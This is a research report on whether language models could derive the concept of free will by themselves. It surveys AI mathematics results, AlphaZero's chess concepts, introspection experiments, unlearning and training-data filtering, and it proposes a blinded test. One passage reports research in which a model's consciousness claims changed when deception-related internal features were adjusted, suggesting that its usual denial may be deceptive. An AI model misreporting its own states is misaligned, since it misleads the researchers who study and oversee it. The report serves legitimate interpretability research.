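A second system seems to have found the same approach. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a run in which many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the problem without internet access, passing partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. After 15 rounds they had a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. The run took place after OpenAI's result, so the published proof could have been in Gemini's training data. If the training ended before the proof appeared, the match suggests that the existing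 literature already contained enough to reach the answer with persistent work.

According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan considers the result real conceptual progress because the model introduced some small new abstractions while solving the problem and did not simply try every possibility. He adds that the model was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature, and that Einstein's leap was of a different kind. His assessment carries some weight because he was senior author on the study by Vafa and colleagues, in which a network predicted orbits almost perfectly without finding the law behind them.

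By the definition used in this report, a concept lets someone sort cases, draw inferences and explain. The idea of letting the degree of a number system grow with the size of a problem does some of this, because people can use it to pick out a family of arrangements, explain why they beat the grid and get suggestions for where else to look. The model had found a new way to use old concepts, but mathematicians did much of the explaining and worked out which part of the method was worth keeping. After reading the proof, Sawin saw that it needed only one prime number where the model had used several, and Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" in that respect.

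Other results from 2026 give less evidence of new concepts, even when the problems were more famous. 爱范儿 reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture in three pages. The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected if any one link breaks, we can choose a collection of loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. On the frame of a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces form such a collection. A three-page proof of a conjecture that had been open for about half a century must contain a good idea, but that idea can be a clever arrangement of existing concepts.

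Anthropic's Fable 5 helped mathematicians find a short counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, one rule turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*), and another undoes it by turning (*u*, *v*) into (*u* − *v*², *v*). The conjecture said that if a rule passes a certain test based on its rates of change, a rule of the same kind can undo it. A counterexample is a rule that passes the test but has no such rule to undo it. Anyone can check it by calculation, whether or not finding it involved a new idea.

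The most famous of these results is not necessarily the best evidence of conceptual originality, because a counterexample can settle an important question without introducing any concept. A concept can also be important long before it settles anything. Epictetus's notion of a free will, for example, was important even though it didn't prove a theorem.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero comes closer to having new concepts without human teachers. It learned chess from the rules and the results of games against itself, without any human games or chess books. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) searched its internal activity for ideas that people might not have.

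Researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse alternatives, and looked for patterns of activity that distinguished them. Most such patterns could be useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. First, another version of AlphaZero had to be able to learn the pattern from examples and then choose better moves in new positions. Second, the pattern had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, since an idea that people already used should fit both about equally well.

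Schut and colleagues then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. The players tried to solve some unaided, studied AlphaZero's choices in them, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. The sample was small, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles, but AlphaZero seems to have formed at least some ideas that expert players lacked and could learn from examples.

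AlphaZero produces moves and evaluations, so none of these ideas came with a name. The researchers had to identify the concepts, and the grandmasters had to guess what the examples had in common. The ideas still fit the definition of a concept, which doesn't require a word, and they make the sceptic's claim that machines can only rearrange human ideas hard to maintain. They don't refute a narrower claim about language models, because AlphaZero never learned from text. It learned by trying moves and seeing whether it won or lost, which a library of chess books doesn't allow.

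### Why neither kind of evidence settles free will

Small models trained on text fairly clean of later ideas mostly fail to reach those ideas, while large models trained on nearly everything produce new mathematics. The models differ in both training text and ability, so we can't tell which matters more. To find out, we would need a model with the ability of OpenAI's and the training text of Machina Mirabilis. Comparing an old-text model with its modern twin is a good start, but a twin can only match an old-text model that exists, and none is close to frontier models in ability.

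The mathematical successes weaken one argument against derivation, that a model can only repeat what its training text stated. Such a model would not have disproved Erdős's conjecture. A model that can connect class field towers to dots on a page could plausibly connect blame to ability, since the second connection is much shorter. But OpenAI gave the model Erdős's question, already precisely stated, in a collection of his problems. A model whose training text lacked the concept of free will would have to find the question itself. It also could not prove its answer, whereas mathematicians could confirm each step of the argument about distances, even though most of them had expected the opposite result.

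Waiting for larger old-text models would not help either, because people had been writing about free will for many centuries before 1900 and no usable cutoff would remove it. Old-text models could be more useful for testing later ideas in the same debate. In 1969, Frankfurt published his first counterexample to the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. It describes a person who acts willingly while somebody stands ready to interfere, and talkie should not have read about such a case. Someone could give talkie the principle and ask for an objection.

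Even a good answer from Talkie would need careful interpretation. In 1690, John Locke described a man who is carried, asleep, into a locked room with someone he has been longing to see. He wakes up and is glad to stay, unaware that he can't leave. Talkie's training text very probably includes this passage, so the model could produce most of Frankfurt's idea by drawing on Locke's example.

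## Whether a model could find the concept in its own workings

Text may not be the only source of the concept. Thomas Reid thought people get the idea of active power from their own voluntary efforts, and a program that chooses between actions could, in principle, observe its own choosing. If it could represent that choosing, it might form the idea that several actions were open to it, even if its training text never described a person as having such a choice.

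### What a robot can do but won't

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that useful robots would need a kind of free will and that programmers would have to design it. McCarthy (2000) distinguishes between having choices and knowing about them. The choices that an agent *P* has in a situation *s* are the set of things it can bring about:

Poss(*P*, *s*) = {*x* | Can(*P*, *x*, *s*)}

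An ordinary chess program has such a set. It lists the legal moves, scores them and plays the one with the highest score. But it never considers the list as a whole. Human players do, for example when they call a position "cramped" because it offers few moves that avoid disaster. McCarthy thought a program would very likely need a richer grasp of its choices to match the chess computer Deep Blue while doing a millionth of the calculation. A robot that knew its options could also notice that it had too few and arrange to have more next time.

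To define "can", McCarthy imagines disconnecting an agent's controls and working them in every possible way. The agent can achieve a result if some way of working the controls would produce it, even if the agent's own program would never do so.

Whether a man can do something then depends on what we count as his controls. If they are his joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would get him over. If they are the nerve signals to his muscles, he can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle without ever having learned. If they are his decisions, he can't ring the president's secret number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy thought people use all these senses of "can" and that none is best.

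None of them explains why the man with a horror of red sweets can't take one, since he would succeed if he decided to. A narrower sense might explain it, but if we keep narrowing, we end up with a sense in which people can do only what they actually do.

### A worked example

Suppose a program drives Nora's van. At five o'clock the van is at the depot, and the program has to get it to the night market as early as possible. It starts with a list of reachable places that contains only the depot. It adds the places it can drive to from there, which are the bridge, the hill and the ferry dock. Then it works out where it can go from each of those.

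| First move | What the program predicts | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the bridge | Market at 5:30 | It can do this, and will |
| Drive to the hill | Market at 5:50 | It can do this, but won't |
| Drive to the dock | The last ferry left at four | It can't reach the market this way |

The program is deterministic, so with the same map and clock it will take the bridge every time. But it can't predict this without first computing what would happen if it took the hill road.

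McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, writes the last step like this, for two actions *a*₁ and *a*₂:

Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the agent prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and *a*₂ otherwise

Result gives the outcome of each action but leaves open which action will happen until Choose picks one. A deterministic program therefore contains a description of an open future, which it needs to decide anything. McCarthy thought that the human sensation of free will comes from being able to observe the stage between these two steps, when we have listed the options but haven't picked one. He called the simplest thought of this kind "I can, but I won't", a remark he credits to Sarah McCarthy at the age of four.

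On this account, behaviour alone can't show whether something has free will. A program for noughts and crosses could compare the consequences of its moves, or it could look up every position in a table and play the same game. Only the first would have free will in McCarthy's sense. He suggested an experiment that would help distinguish prediction from memorised responses in apes. An ape pushes a prize off a shelf to the left or the right, and six adjustable baffles then deflect it either to the ape or to a rival. The baffles have 2⁶ = 64 possible arrangements. If an ape that had practised on 32 of them could solve the other 32 straight away, we could reasonably conclude that the ape was predicting where the prize would go.

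### How a label could feel like freedom

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) gives a similar explanation of why people feel free. A planner has to label some states as reachable, as the program did with the hill and the bridge. Yudkowsky thinks that human brains do this too, and that the label feels like "I could do that". People take the open options to be part of the world rather than labels, much as someone who hasn't looked at a tossed coin may think the uncertainty belongs to the coin.

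This would also explain why determinism seems threatening. When people hear that the past fixes everything, they take it to mean that only one action is possible, which contradicts the labels. *Possibility and Could-ness* argues that there is no contradiction. The van could take the hill road in the sense that it would get there if the program chose that road, even if it is physically impossible for the program to choose it. This "could" differs from the one in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which is about probability.

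If this is right, planning could give a model a reason to treat determinism as a problem, which predicting the endings of stories can't. A planner also trained on a physics textbook would have two descriptions of its own next action, one with several possible outcomes and one with a single outcome. If it identified the apparent conflict between them, it would be close to the philosophical problem of free will without having been trained on any philosophy.

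People who replied to Yudkowsky pointed out weaknesses in the account. One said it was almost exactly classical compatibilism, which has well-known difficulties, and the case of the red sweets is indeed a problem for Yudkowsky's phrase "if I wanted". Another imagined someone altering Yudkowsky's brain and argued that a process like the one Yudkowsky described might be necessary for choice and responsibility but wouldn't be sufficient. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that our minds may never list many of the things we could do. Daniel could have left the party even if he never thought of leaving, and Nora might be angrier with him for not thinking of it.

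### What the van program lacks

The program has a list of options but not the concept of free will. It can't judge whether Daniel or the neighbour deserves to be shouted at, and it couldn't explain its own label. McCarthy would agree, since he says that chess programs choose but aren't conscious of choosing, that thinking about one's own free will requires further structure, and that praise and blame require still more.

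The program would still have to do three things. It would have to think about the list of options itself. It would have to apply the same idea to other people, so that it could put "drive home by six" on Daniel's list and leave it off the neighbour's. It would also have to connect these lists with blame. A model could learn this last connection from text, because in thousands of stories people shout at someone who had a better option and didn't take it. So planning might supply the idea of an open option, and the stories might connect that idea to blame.

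It is less clear that language models have anything like the van program's list. A model's probabilities for the next token are closer to the "could" in the sentence about heart attacks than to a set of options, because a model can give "truth" a probability of 90% and "police" 4% without comparing what would follow from writing each. A model that reasons in writing does often list options and compare them, but usually in words such as "could" and "instead", which it learned from people.

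Some evidence suggests that models also plan internally. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on a study that found a "J-space" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026) describes the J-space as patterns of activity for tokens that the model is poised to report. Dehaene and Naccache compare it to the global workspace, which, in their theory of consciousness, makes selected information available to the rest of the mind. They write that training didn't explicitly promote the J-space, and that it appeared because it was useful for flexible planning. If the options that a model rejects pass through something like this, the model might be able to describe them. But a model could be ready to produce the word "hill" without representing the hill road as something one could have taken.

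### Machines that have never heard of consciousness

The closest proposals for a test concern consciousness. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner designed the AI Consciousness Test to check whether a machine can talk about inner experience without having learned to from people. They propose cutting the machine off from the internet and from any knowledge of consciousness and neuroscience, because people can program even a simple robot to talk convincingly about having feelings.

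The test has several levels. At the lowest, the examiner asks whether the machine thinks of itself as anything other than its physical self. Higher levels test whether it can make sense of ideas such as swapping bodies or surviving death, and whether it can discuss philosophical problems about consciousness. At the highest level, the machine must invent and use a concept of consciousness on its own.

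Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, described a similar experiment in Stanford eCorner's *A Test for AI Consciousness* (2023). Developers would train an AI system on plain facts about balls, castles and toys, and its teachers would mention only the most superficial parts of their own experience. Then somebody would describe consciousness to it. Sutskever said he would find it convincing if the system replied that it had been feeling the same thing but hadn't known how to express it. He thought nobody could run the experiment until AI systems could learn much faster from less data.

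A system that passed Sutskever's test would show recognition, because somebody explains the idea to it first. Only the top level of Schneider and Turner's test requires derivation. To apply Sutskever's test to free will, a researcher would tell a model that people sometimes feel several actions are open to them, and see whether it responds that this describes what happens when it plans.

Yudkowsky (2024) put the idea into a short story, "The Owned Ones", in which human travellers find a planet where a species called the Owners keeps another species as servants. The Owned Ones learn to speak by reading at least a million books. The Owners then train them to say they feel neither pleasure nor pain. If one gives a different answer, the Owners touch its left horn, which makes it less likely to give that answer again. The travellers ask whether anyone has raised an Owned One on books that never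 discuss consciousness, self-awareness, pain or pleasure, and never mention lawful rights or freedom, and then asked it whether it would prefer not to be owned. The Owners say this sounds expensive, and whoever filtered the books would probably miss something.

Freedom is the closest item on that list to free will. If Frede is right, removing political freedom from the books would remove one of the main ideas Epictetus used. But the travellers can't ask their question without the words "prefer" and "owned", and an Owned One that understood both would already know a good deal about freedom.

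One reader of the story suggested, while allowing that it could be totally wrong, that the Owners would have done better to predict that the experiment would find nothing, because training favours the simplest program that fits the text. On this view, a system would not learn to represent itself if neither the text nor the tasks required it. Others replied that developers now train models on long tasks that do seem to require self-representation, since solving a hard problem often involves knowing what one is good at. The same could be true of choices, since a model trained to complete a day's work on a computer must constantly choose what to try next, whereas a model trained only to predict stories may have little use for a list of its own options.

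### How much may the subject know?

The philosophers David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel object that Schneider and Turner's machine must know enough to take part in a conversation. It needs words for reactions such as fear or sadness, and knowledge of parts of the world closely connected with consciousness. It isn't clear how much of this a powerful learner could be given before it might work out the rest. Deciding how much talk of choice and blame to remove from a training text raises much the same difficulty.

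Robert Long, another philosopher, likes Sutskever's experiment and thinks a positive result would be strong evidence of consciousness, although a system could be conscious and still fail. But he asks where the system in Sutskever's example learned the words "feeling" and "know". If the developers removed them from the training text, the system couldn't give the reply Sutskever imagines, and if they left them in, it had already read a lot about minds. Long also imagines a system replying that the description sounds a bit like something it has felt, but not exactly. We might then have to accept that the system is conscious in some ways and not in others, or that our theories don't cover it.

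A positive answer might also show only that the model had reconstructed the idea from human writing. Even novels that never discuss consciousness are full of people who wonder, remember and deceive. An intelligent alien that had never felt anything could read them, work out that humans believe they have an inner life, and produce a convincing description of one.

This objection weakens a test of consciousness more than a test of free will. A consciousness test is supposed to show whether the machine has experiences, and an idea reconstructed from novels doesn't show that. But if a model worked out the concept of free will from novels that never state it, that would count as deriving the concept. The objection would matter to a test of free will only if we claimed that the model had found the concept by observing itself. To support that claim, we would need evidence that the model's account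 of its choices depends on how it actually makes them.

### Attempts to run the experiment

In 2026, two people published an online proposal to train a language model on text that never mentions consciousness or similar ideas. They estimated that a model large enough to give meaningful results would need about a trillion weights and cost $3 million to $30 million in computing. Preparing the filtered text might add another $1 million. An independent tester would try to sneak mentions of consciousness past the filter. The two would publish both the filtered text and what they had removed.

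They hoped to settle what it means when a model says it is conscious. Other researchers had found that a model claimed to be conscious when they turned down internal features associated with deception, and denied it when they turned those features up. The model may believe it is conscious and treat its usual denial as a lie. Or it may have learned from its training text that nearly everything that writes is conscious, or at least thinks it is. A model that had never read about consciousness could not have learned this from people. We could ask the same about a model that says "I could have answered differently".

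The paper cited a research group's view that interesting introspective abilities appear only in models with at least 70 billion weights. One person disagreed, saying that 30 billion might be enough. Another said that the 70 billion figure was one member's estimate, not the group's shared view.

The proposal also mentions a control experiment in which the same procedure removes a different idea, such as love. Someone who replied thought this control should come first. If a model recovered the ideas of love and consciousness about equally well, the result would mainly show how models learn from indirect evidence. If it recovered consciousness more easily, that difference would need explaining. A model with the concept of free will removed would be another useful comparison.

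Someone else replied that they were already running a smaller version of the experiment. They had trained models with about 3 billion weights and planned final ones with about 8 billion, but had spent the past month on the filters because it was hard to catch everything. They didn't want to announce a positive result and then have someone find obvious discussions of consciousness in the training text. They planned to test for some of the strange intuitions people have about experience, for example that I can doubt what my experience tells me about the world but not that I am having it. They avoided asking models whether they were conscious, because a model couldn't learn what the word meant from properly filtered text. The person hoped to publish preliminary results within weeks, but neither project appears to have published any by early December 2026.

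*Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) suggests an easier approach using WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia. It argues that WikiBERT's failure to talk as if it were conscious shows that such talk comes from more personal writing. This is weak evidence because Wikipedia has long articles about consciousness and free will, so the training text contained both ideas. BERT models are also built to fill in missing words, not to hold conversations, so they would be poor at talking about themselves whatever text they were trained on.

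Ordinary models give inconsistent answers about their own experience. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that models from three families often described experiences after prompts that directed their attention to their own processing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described "a quiet alertness" in one condition and denied having any experience in another. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (2026), Kaiser and Enderby asked open models with 0.6 billion to 120 billion weights more than a hundred questions, and trained classifiers on the models' internal activity to check the answers. The models consistently denied being sentient. A model's account of its own choices could depend just as much on how somebody asks.

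### Can models detect their own states?

Another way to test self-reports is to change something inside a model and see whether its report changes. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, began doing this in 2025 by injecting "thoughts" into Claude models, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026).

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's internal activity when someone asked it about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern that stood for dust. He then added the pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the injection strength and place in the network that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the right concept about 20%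 of the time. It did this before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have got the answer by reading its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

Most attempts failed even under the best conditions. Sometimes the model denied noticing anything and then wrote about the injected concept. Lindsey thinks the model may have made up many of the details it reported, such as how a thought "felt". The base models he tested had a fairly high rate of false alarms and did no better overall than they would have with no ability to notice injected concepts, so post-training seems to matter.

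Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to free will. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's own answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model said the word was an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for bread into its activity from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as its own. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity. People make a similar distinction when they say "I meant to do that" or "that wasn't me", and they use it to decide whom to blame. The experiment also shows that the model can easily be wrong about this, since it hadn't chosen the word in either case.

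In all these experiments, the prompt supplied much of the idea. The prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its "mind". When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 20% of its answers were positive without an injection and 42% were positive with one. But only two of the 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

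*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect of the prompt. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights usually denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its internal activity contained clear signs of detection. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model also got better at identifying the concept, improving from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification among nine equally likely concepts would be log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. A model trained on filtered text might similarly have some information about its own choices but not report it until somebody explained what to look for. It would then be recognising the concept, as in Sutskever's experiment.

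### Is it introspection?

Some of a model's apparent self-knowledge comes from reading its own text. In one study, a model seemed able to tell its own temperature, the setting that controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that later work showed the model's answer followed the style of the text it had written, whatever the real setting was. Anyone else could have made the same guess from that text.

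Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model's report to depend on something inside the model that isn't available from the prompt. It also requires the model to represent its own state as a state, not merely be affected by it. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity passes a certain level could detect injections reliably without representing anything about itself.

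They tested the first condition by repeating experiments in which models had learned to predict labels calculated from their own internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input did at least as well as the models. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, because the injected pattern isn't in the prompt. But a model could pass his test by noticing that something was odd, without knowing that somebody had changed its internal activity. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish an injection from the effect of the prompt. The researchers couldn't test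 Lindsey's Claude models, so the result doesn't show that those models would make the same mistake.

Other findings are more encouraging. Singh and colleagues describe a study by Plunkett and others, who trained models to make decisions in which each feature had a randomly chosen level of importance. The models could then report accurately how much each feature counted. They couldn't have read this anywhere, although they may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it. In another study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had the same information about it. But *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities, and it calls the evidence mixed.

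People are often wrong about their own choices too. In classic psychology experiments that the same survey mentions, participants confidently gave reasons that had not caused their actions. They still had the concept of free will, and if Yudkowsky is right, people's idea of open options comes partly from mistaking a label in their minds for a feature of the world. So a model might not need accurate introspection to arrive at the concept, as long as some trace of the options it had rejected reached the processes that produce its explanations. Lindsey injected concepts such as bread and dust, so his results don't show whether a model can detect an action it considered but rejected.

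## How to test whether a model derived free will by itself

Nobody has yet trained a capable language model on text without free will and then asked it about blame. The closest experiment concerns computer algorithms. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made models forget famous algorithms and tested whether they could reinvent them with different amounts of help. A test for free will could go like this:

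1. Decide how much of the concept to remove, and publish the scoring rules before training starts.
2. Filter the training text, and pay an independent team to try to sneak passages past the filter.
3. Train a model on the filtered text, and train others for comparison.
4. Turn them into assistants without teaching them about choice and blame.
5. Question each model, starting with prompts that give almost no help.
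6. Give the answers to graders who don't know which model wrote them.

The graded prompts follow Zhao and colleagues, and much of the filtering follows Rathi and Radford. The combination of the two, the scoring, most of the controls and all the figures for free will are new to this report, so nobody has tested them. Filtering and training would cost by far the most, and there are two cheaper routes to consider first.

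### Why a date cutoff won't work

Training a model only on old text avoids most of the filtering, but too little text survives from before the concept of free will. If Epictetus was the first to have the concept, the training text would have to stop in the first century CE. A blog post, *How much Greek survives from the classical period?* (2008), counts about 7.2 million Greek words from before 1 CE in a standard digital collection. The total reaches 14.8 million by 200, around the time of Alexander of Aphrodisias, and 20.2 million by 300. These counts exclude the roughly one-tenth of the collection that has no definite date.

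The small models that learned the grammar of "let alone" trained on about 100 million words, and talkie trained on 260 billion tokens. The Greek collection has since grown to more than 80 million words, according to the UCSB Library, and now includes a large number of medieval texts. Even the whole collection, including centuries of Christian writing about sin and choice, is smaller than the small models' training text. Adding other ancient languages would still leave far less than the billions of words that a fluent model needs.

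The date of a text is also a poor guide to the ideas in it. Much of what the early Stoics wrote survives only in quotations by later authors, some of whom were themselves arguing about fate and responsibility.

### Why unlearning isn't enough

Unlearning starts with a finished model and trains it to forget something. Many methods minimise a combined penalty:

*L* = *L*(forget) + *λL*(retain)

The first part grows when the model shows the unwanted knowledge, and the second grows when it gets worse at everything else. The number *λ* sets the balance between them. This method takes far less computation than training a new model, but the knowledge often comes back.

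Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested several unlearning methods on a model with 6 billion weights. One method lowered the model's accuracy on the chosen material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. A single training pass on the same material raised it back to about 77%. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that about 24 training steps on sentences that had a similar structure, but didn't repeat the material, almost fully restored what a model had unlearned.

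Marosi and Antal compared chess models that had unlearned a skill with models that had never learned it. They made models unlearn how to answer checks, then resumed training on everything except the replies to check. They measured how the models divided probability between legal replies and moves that left the king under attack. Within 12 steps, the legal replies' share was 81% to 91% in the models that had unlearned them. In models that had never trained on the replies, the share changed by less than 3 percentage points. Rathi and Radford found a similar gap in medicine, where their largest unlearned model needed about a thirteenth as much text to recover as a model whose training text had never contained the medical words.

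Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should call a method "unlearning" only if it leaves a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. They think many published methods only suppress what a model reveals. So if a model explained free will after being made to unlearn it, we couldn't tell whether it had worked the idea out or remembered it.

A failure would also be hard to interpret. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that a model retrained without certain examples may still get them right by generalising from the rest, which is the ability a test of derivation should measure. But Zhao and colleagues' method rewards a model for readable answers that reveal nothing about the algorithm. Applied to free will, it could teach a model to avoid the idea even after working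 it out. Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping the programming problems used in the test out of the unlearning stage.

Triantafillou and colleagues also say that their definition of unlearning a concept works only if there is a definite set of examples to remove. They say the ability to detect edges in images, for example, may have no such set. Free will seems closer to edge detection than to the "concepts" in Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*. Those concepts are people or events and the facts about them, such as that Harry Potter defeated Voldemort.

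Removing a concept more aggressively can damage others. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, tested thirteen methods for making an image generator forget things such as horses. After one of the gentler methods, it no longer drew a horse when asked for one, but it still drew one when the prompt mentioned a jockey at a racetrack. A harsher method prevented this but also ruined its donkeys. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

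*γ* ≥ *κ*(1 − *ε*) / *L*

where *γ* is the average disturbance to the model's activity for other concepts, *κ* is the share of the target's region of activity that overlaps with theirs, *ε* is the highest remaining chance of producing the target, and *L* measures how strongly the images depend on that activity. They estimated *κ* at 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs. Nobody has measured it for free will, but an idea so close to ability, permission and blame is probably more like a dog than a castle.

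### Filtering the text

The remaining option is to train a new model on filtered text. Of the four degrees of absence, the best for a first test is probably the one that removes the name, the definitions and the philosophical and religious arguments, but leaves ordinary quarrels like Nora's. The model would still learn enough language to answer questions. We would test whether it can form a general idea from scattered judgements about blame, and notice that this idea seems to conflict with our actions having causes.

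A list of forbidden phrases would miss too much, such as Daniel's remark about causes from before he was born. Rathi and Radford's medical filter used a small language model to classify each token from the words on both sides of it, since "virus" can be a medical or a computing term. The filter removed individual tokens, which limited medical ability much more than removing whole documents did. In their largest models, removing tokens was equivalent to dividing the computing power used to learn medicine by about 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing documents.

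Cutting out only single words about free will could leave text that hints at the concept. Someone who reads "If everything was settled before he was born, then nobody has ___" can guess much of what belongs in the blank. It would be safer to use the token filter to find such sentences and then remove the whole passage around them.

Suppose the training text contains 100,000 documents on free will and the filter catches 99% of them. If the remaining 1,000 documents have 1,000 words each, the model will still train on a million words about free will, about as many as in ten novels. The 99% may be optimistic, because Rathi and Radford's best filter for medical text disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and medicine has a more distinctive vocabulary than free will. They also note that GPT-2 learned some basic French, although OpenAI trained it on English documents with only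 occasional bits of French.

The independent team can estimate how much the filter misses by planting its own passages before the filter runs. These could include a sermon, a country song, a time-travel story and a lawyer's closing speech. If the filter misses a fraction *p* of such passages, the chance that it catches all *n* planted ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the team to be 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than 1%, the filter would have to catch about 300 in a row.

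| Share the filter catches | Documents left out of 100,000 | Planted passages it must catch in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | about 30 |
| 99% | 1,000 | about 300 |
| 99.9% | 100 | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 10 | about 30,000 |

Before training, the team has to remove any planted passages that got through the filter, or the audit itself will add the concept to the training text. Even if the filter catches every planted passage, it may miss disguises that the team didn't think of.

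Leaks are worse for common material. If a filter catches a share *c* of the unwanted documents, and other text from the same source replaces them, the material ends up at

(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ac*)

of its original frequency, where *a* is the share of the text that those documents made up. For rare material this is close to 1 − *c*, so a 99% filter leaves about 1%. But in Marosi and Antal's chess data, games containing a check made up 94.2% of the text. A filter that caught 99% of those games would leave replies to check about 15% as common as before. Philosophical arguments about free will are rare enough for this not to matter much. Ordinary talk of blame may not be, which is another reason to leave it in for a first test.

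Post-training needs the same filter. The example conversations could be about cooking or arithmetic, and the rewards could come from math and code that a program can check, because human or AI raters could reintroduce the concept of free will. The people who grade the test can know about free will, as long as nobody trains the model on their scores. The model should also have no internet access.

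### What to ask

The prompts should go from least to most helpful, and each should start a new conversation so that a helpful prompt can't influence the answer to a less helpful one.

| Prompt | What it supplies | What a good answer would count as |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday cases of blame | People's actions and how others reacted | Derivation |
| A perfectly predictable person | A case that may seem puzzling | Derivation with a hint |
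| A full explanation of free will | The concept itself | Recognition |

The everyday cases would be pairs like Daniel and the neighbour. The examiner would ask what explains the different reactions, whether they are fair, and what might make the model change its mind. The examiner shouldn't mention choice or causes. For the predictable person, the prompt could be:

> A clerk knows everything that happened before Daniel was born and has worked out from it everything he will ever do. Each night she writes down what he will do the next day and seals it in an envelope. She has never been wrong. On Friday Daniel stays at a party until midnight, and Nora shouts at him for bringing her van back late. Then Nora opens Friday's envelope, which says he will stay until midnight. What, if anything, should Nora think now?

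Prediction alone isn't much of a threat to free will. Most of us can predict that a friend will turn down a plate of slugs without concluding that the friend had no choice. The clerk's case is harder because she worked everything out from facts that were settled before Daniel existed.

After the full explanation, the model would have to apply the idea to unfamiliar cases, because it could easily repeat the explanation without understanding it. A good case would be a gambler whose medicine caused his compulsion, presented both with and without a warning from his doctor about that side effect.

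A model can apparently recognize and use an idea that it can't derive by itself. Zhao and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 12 billion weights on 20 algorithms, with 128 attempts at each level of help. For nine of the algorithms, including Strassen's fast method for multiplying grids of numbers, no model succeeded without hints. Gemma-4-12B never recovered Strassen's method without help or with a general hint, but succeeded in 88.3% of attempts when the prompt explained the method step by step.

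Every model must get the same number of attempts and need the same number of good answers to pass, because one lucky answer in a hundred would prove little. Models also need prompting to continue. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, models wrote less after each failure and sometimes blamed the testing software. Feedback from another copy of itself raised one model's success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, but didn't help it recover any additional algorithms. In a test for free will, an examiner could safely ask "Is there anything else?", but saying which part of an answer was good would be a hint.

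### How to score the answers

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a similar test for scientific results, in which a proof checker or hidden software tests determine whether the model succeeded. Free will has no such checker, so people have to grade the answers. They could look for four elements, shown here with sentences from an imaginary good answer about the envelope.

| Element | Sentence that would earn credit |
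|---|---|
| Open alternatives | "Daniel could get home by six, and the neighbour couldn't." |
| Being up to the person | "Which way the evening went depended on Daniel." |
| Conflict with prior causes | "But the envelope makes it look as if it depended on things from before he was born." |
| Link to responsibility | "If it did, I can't see what right Nora has to be angry with him, or anyone with anyone." |

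The model doesn't have to use the word "free" and may make up its own. Saying only that Daniel had alternatives, or that staying was up to him, should earn little credit in this version of the test, because the training text still contains people saying "You could have left." To pass, a model would have to state a general link between such remarks and responsibility, and raise their conflict with prior causes.

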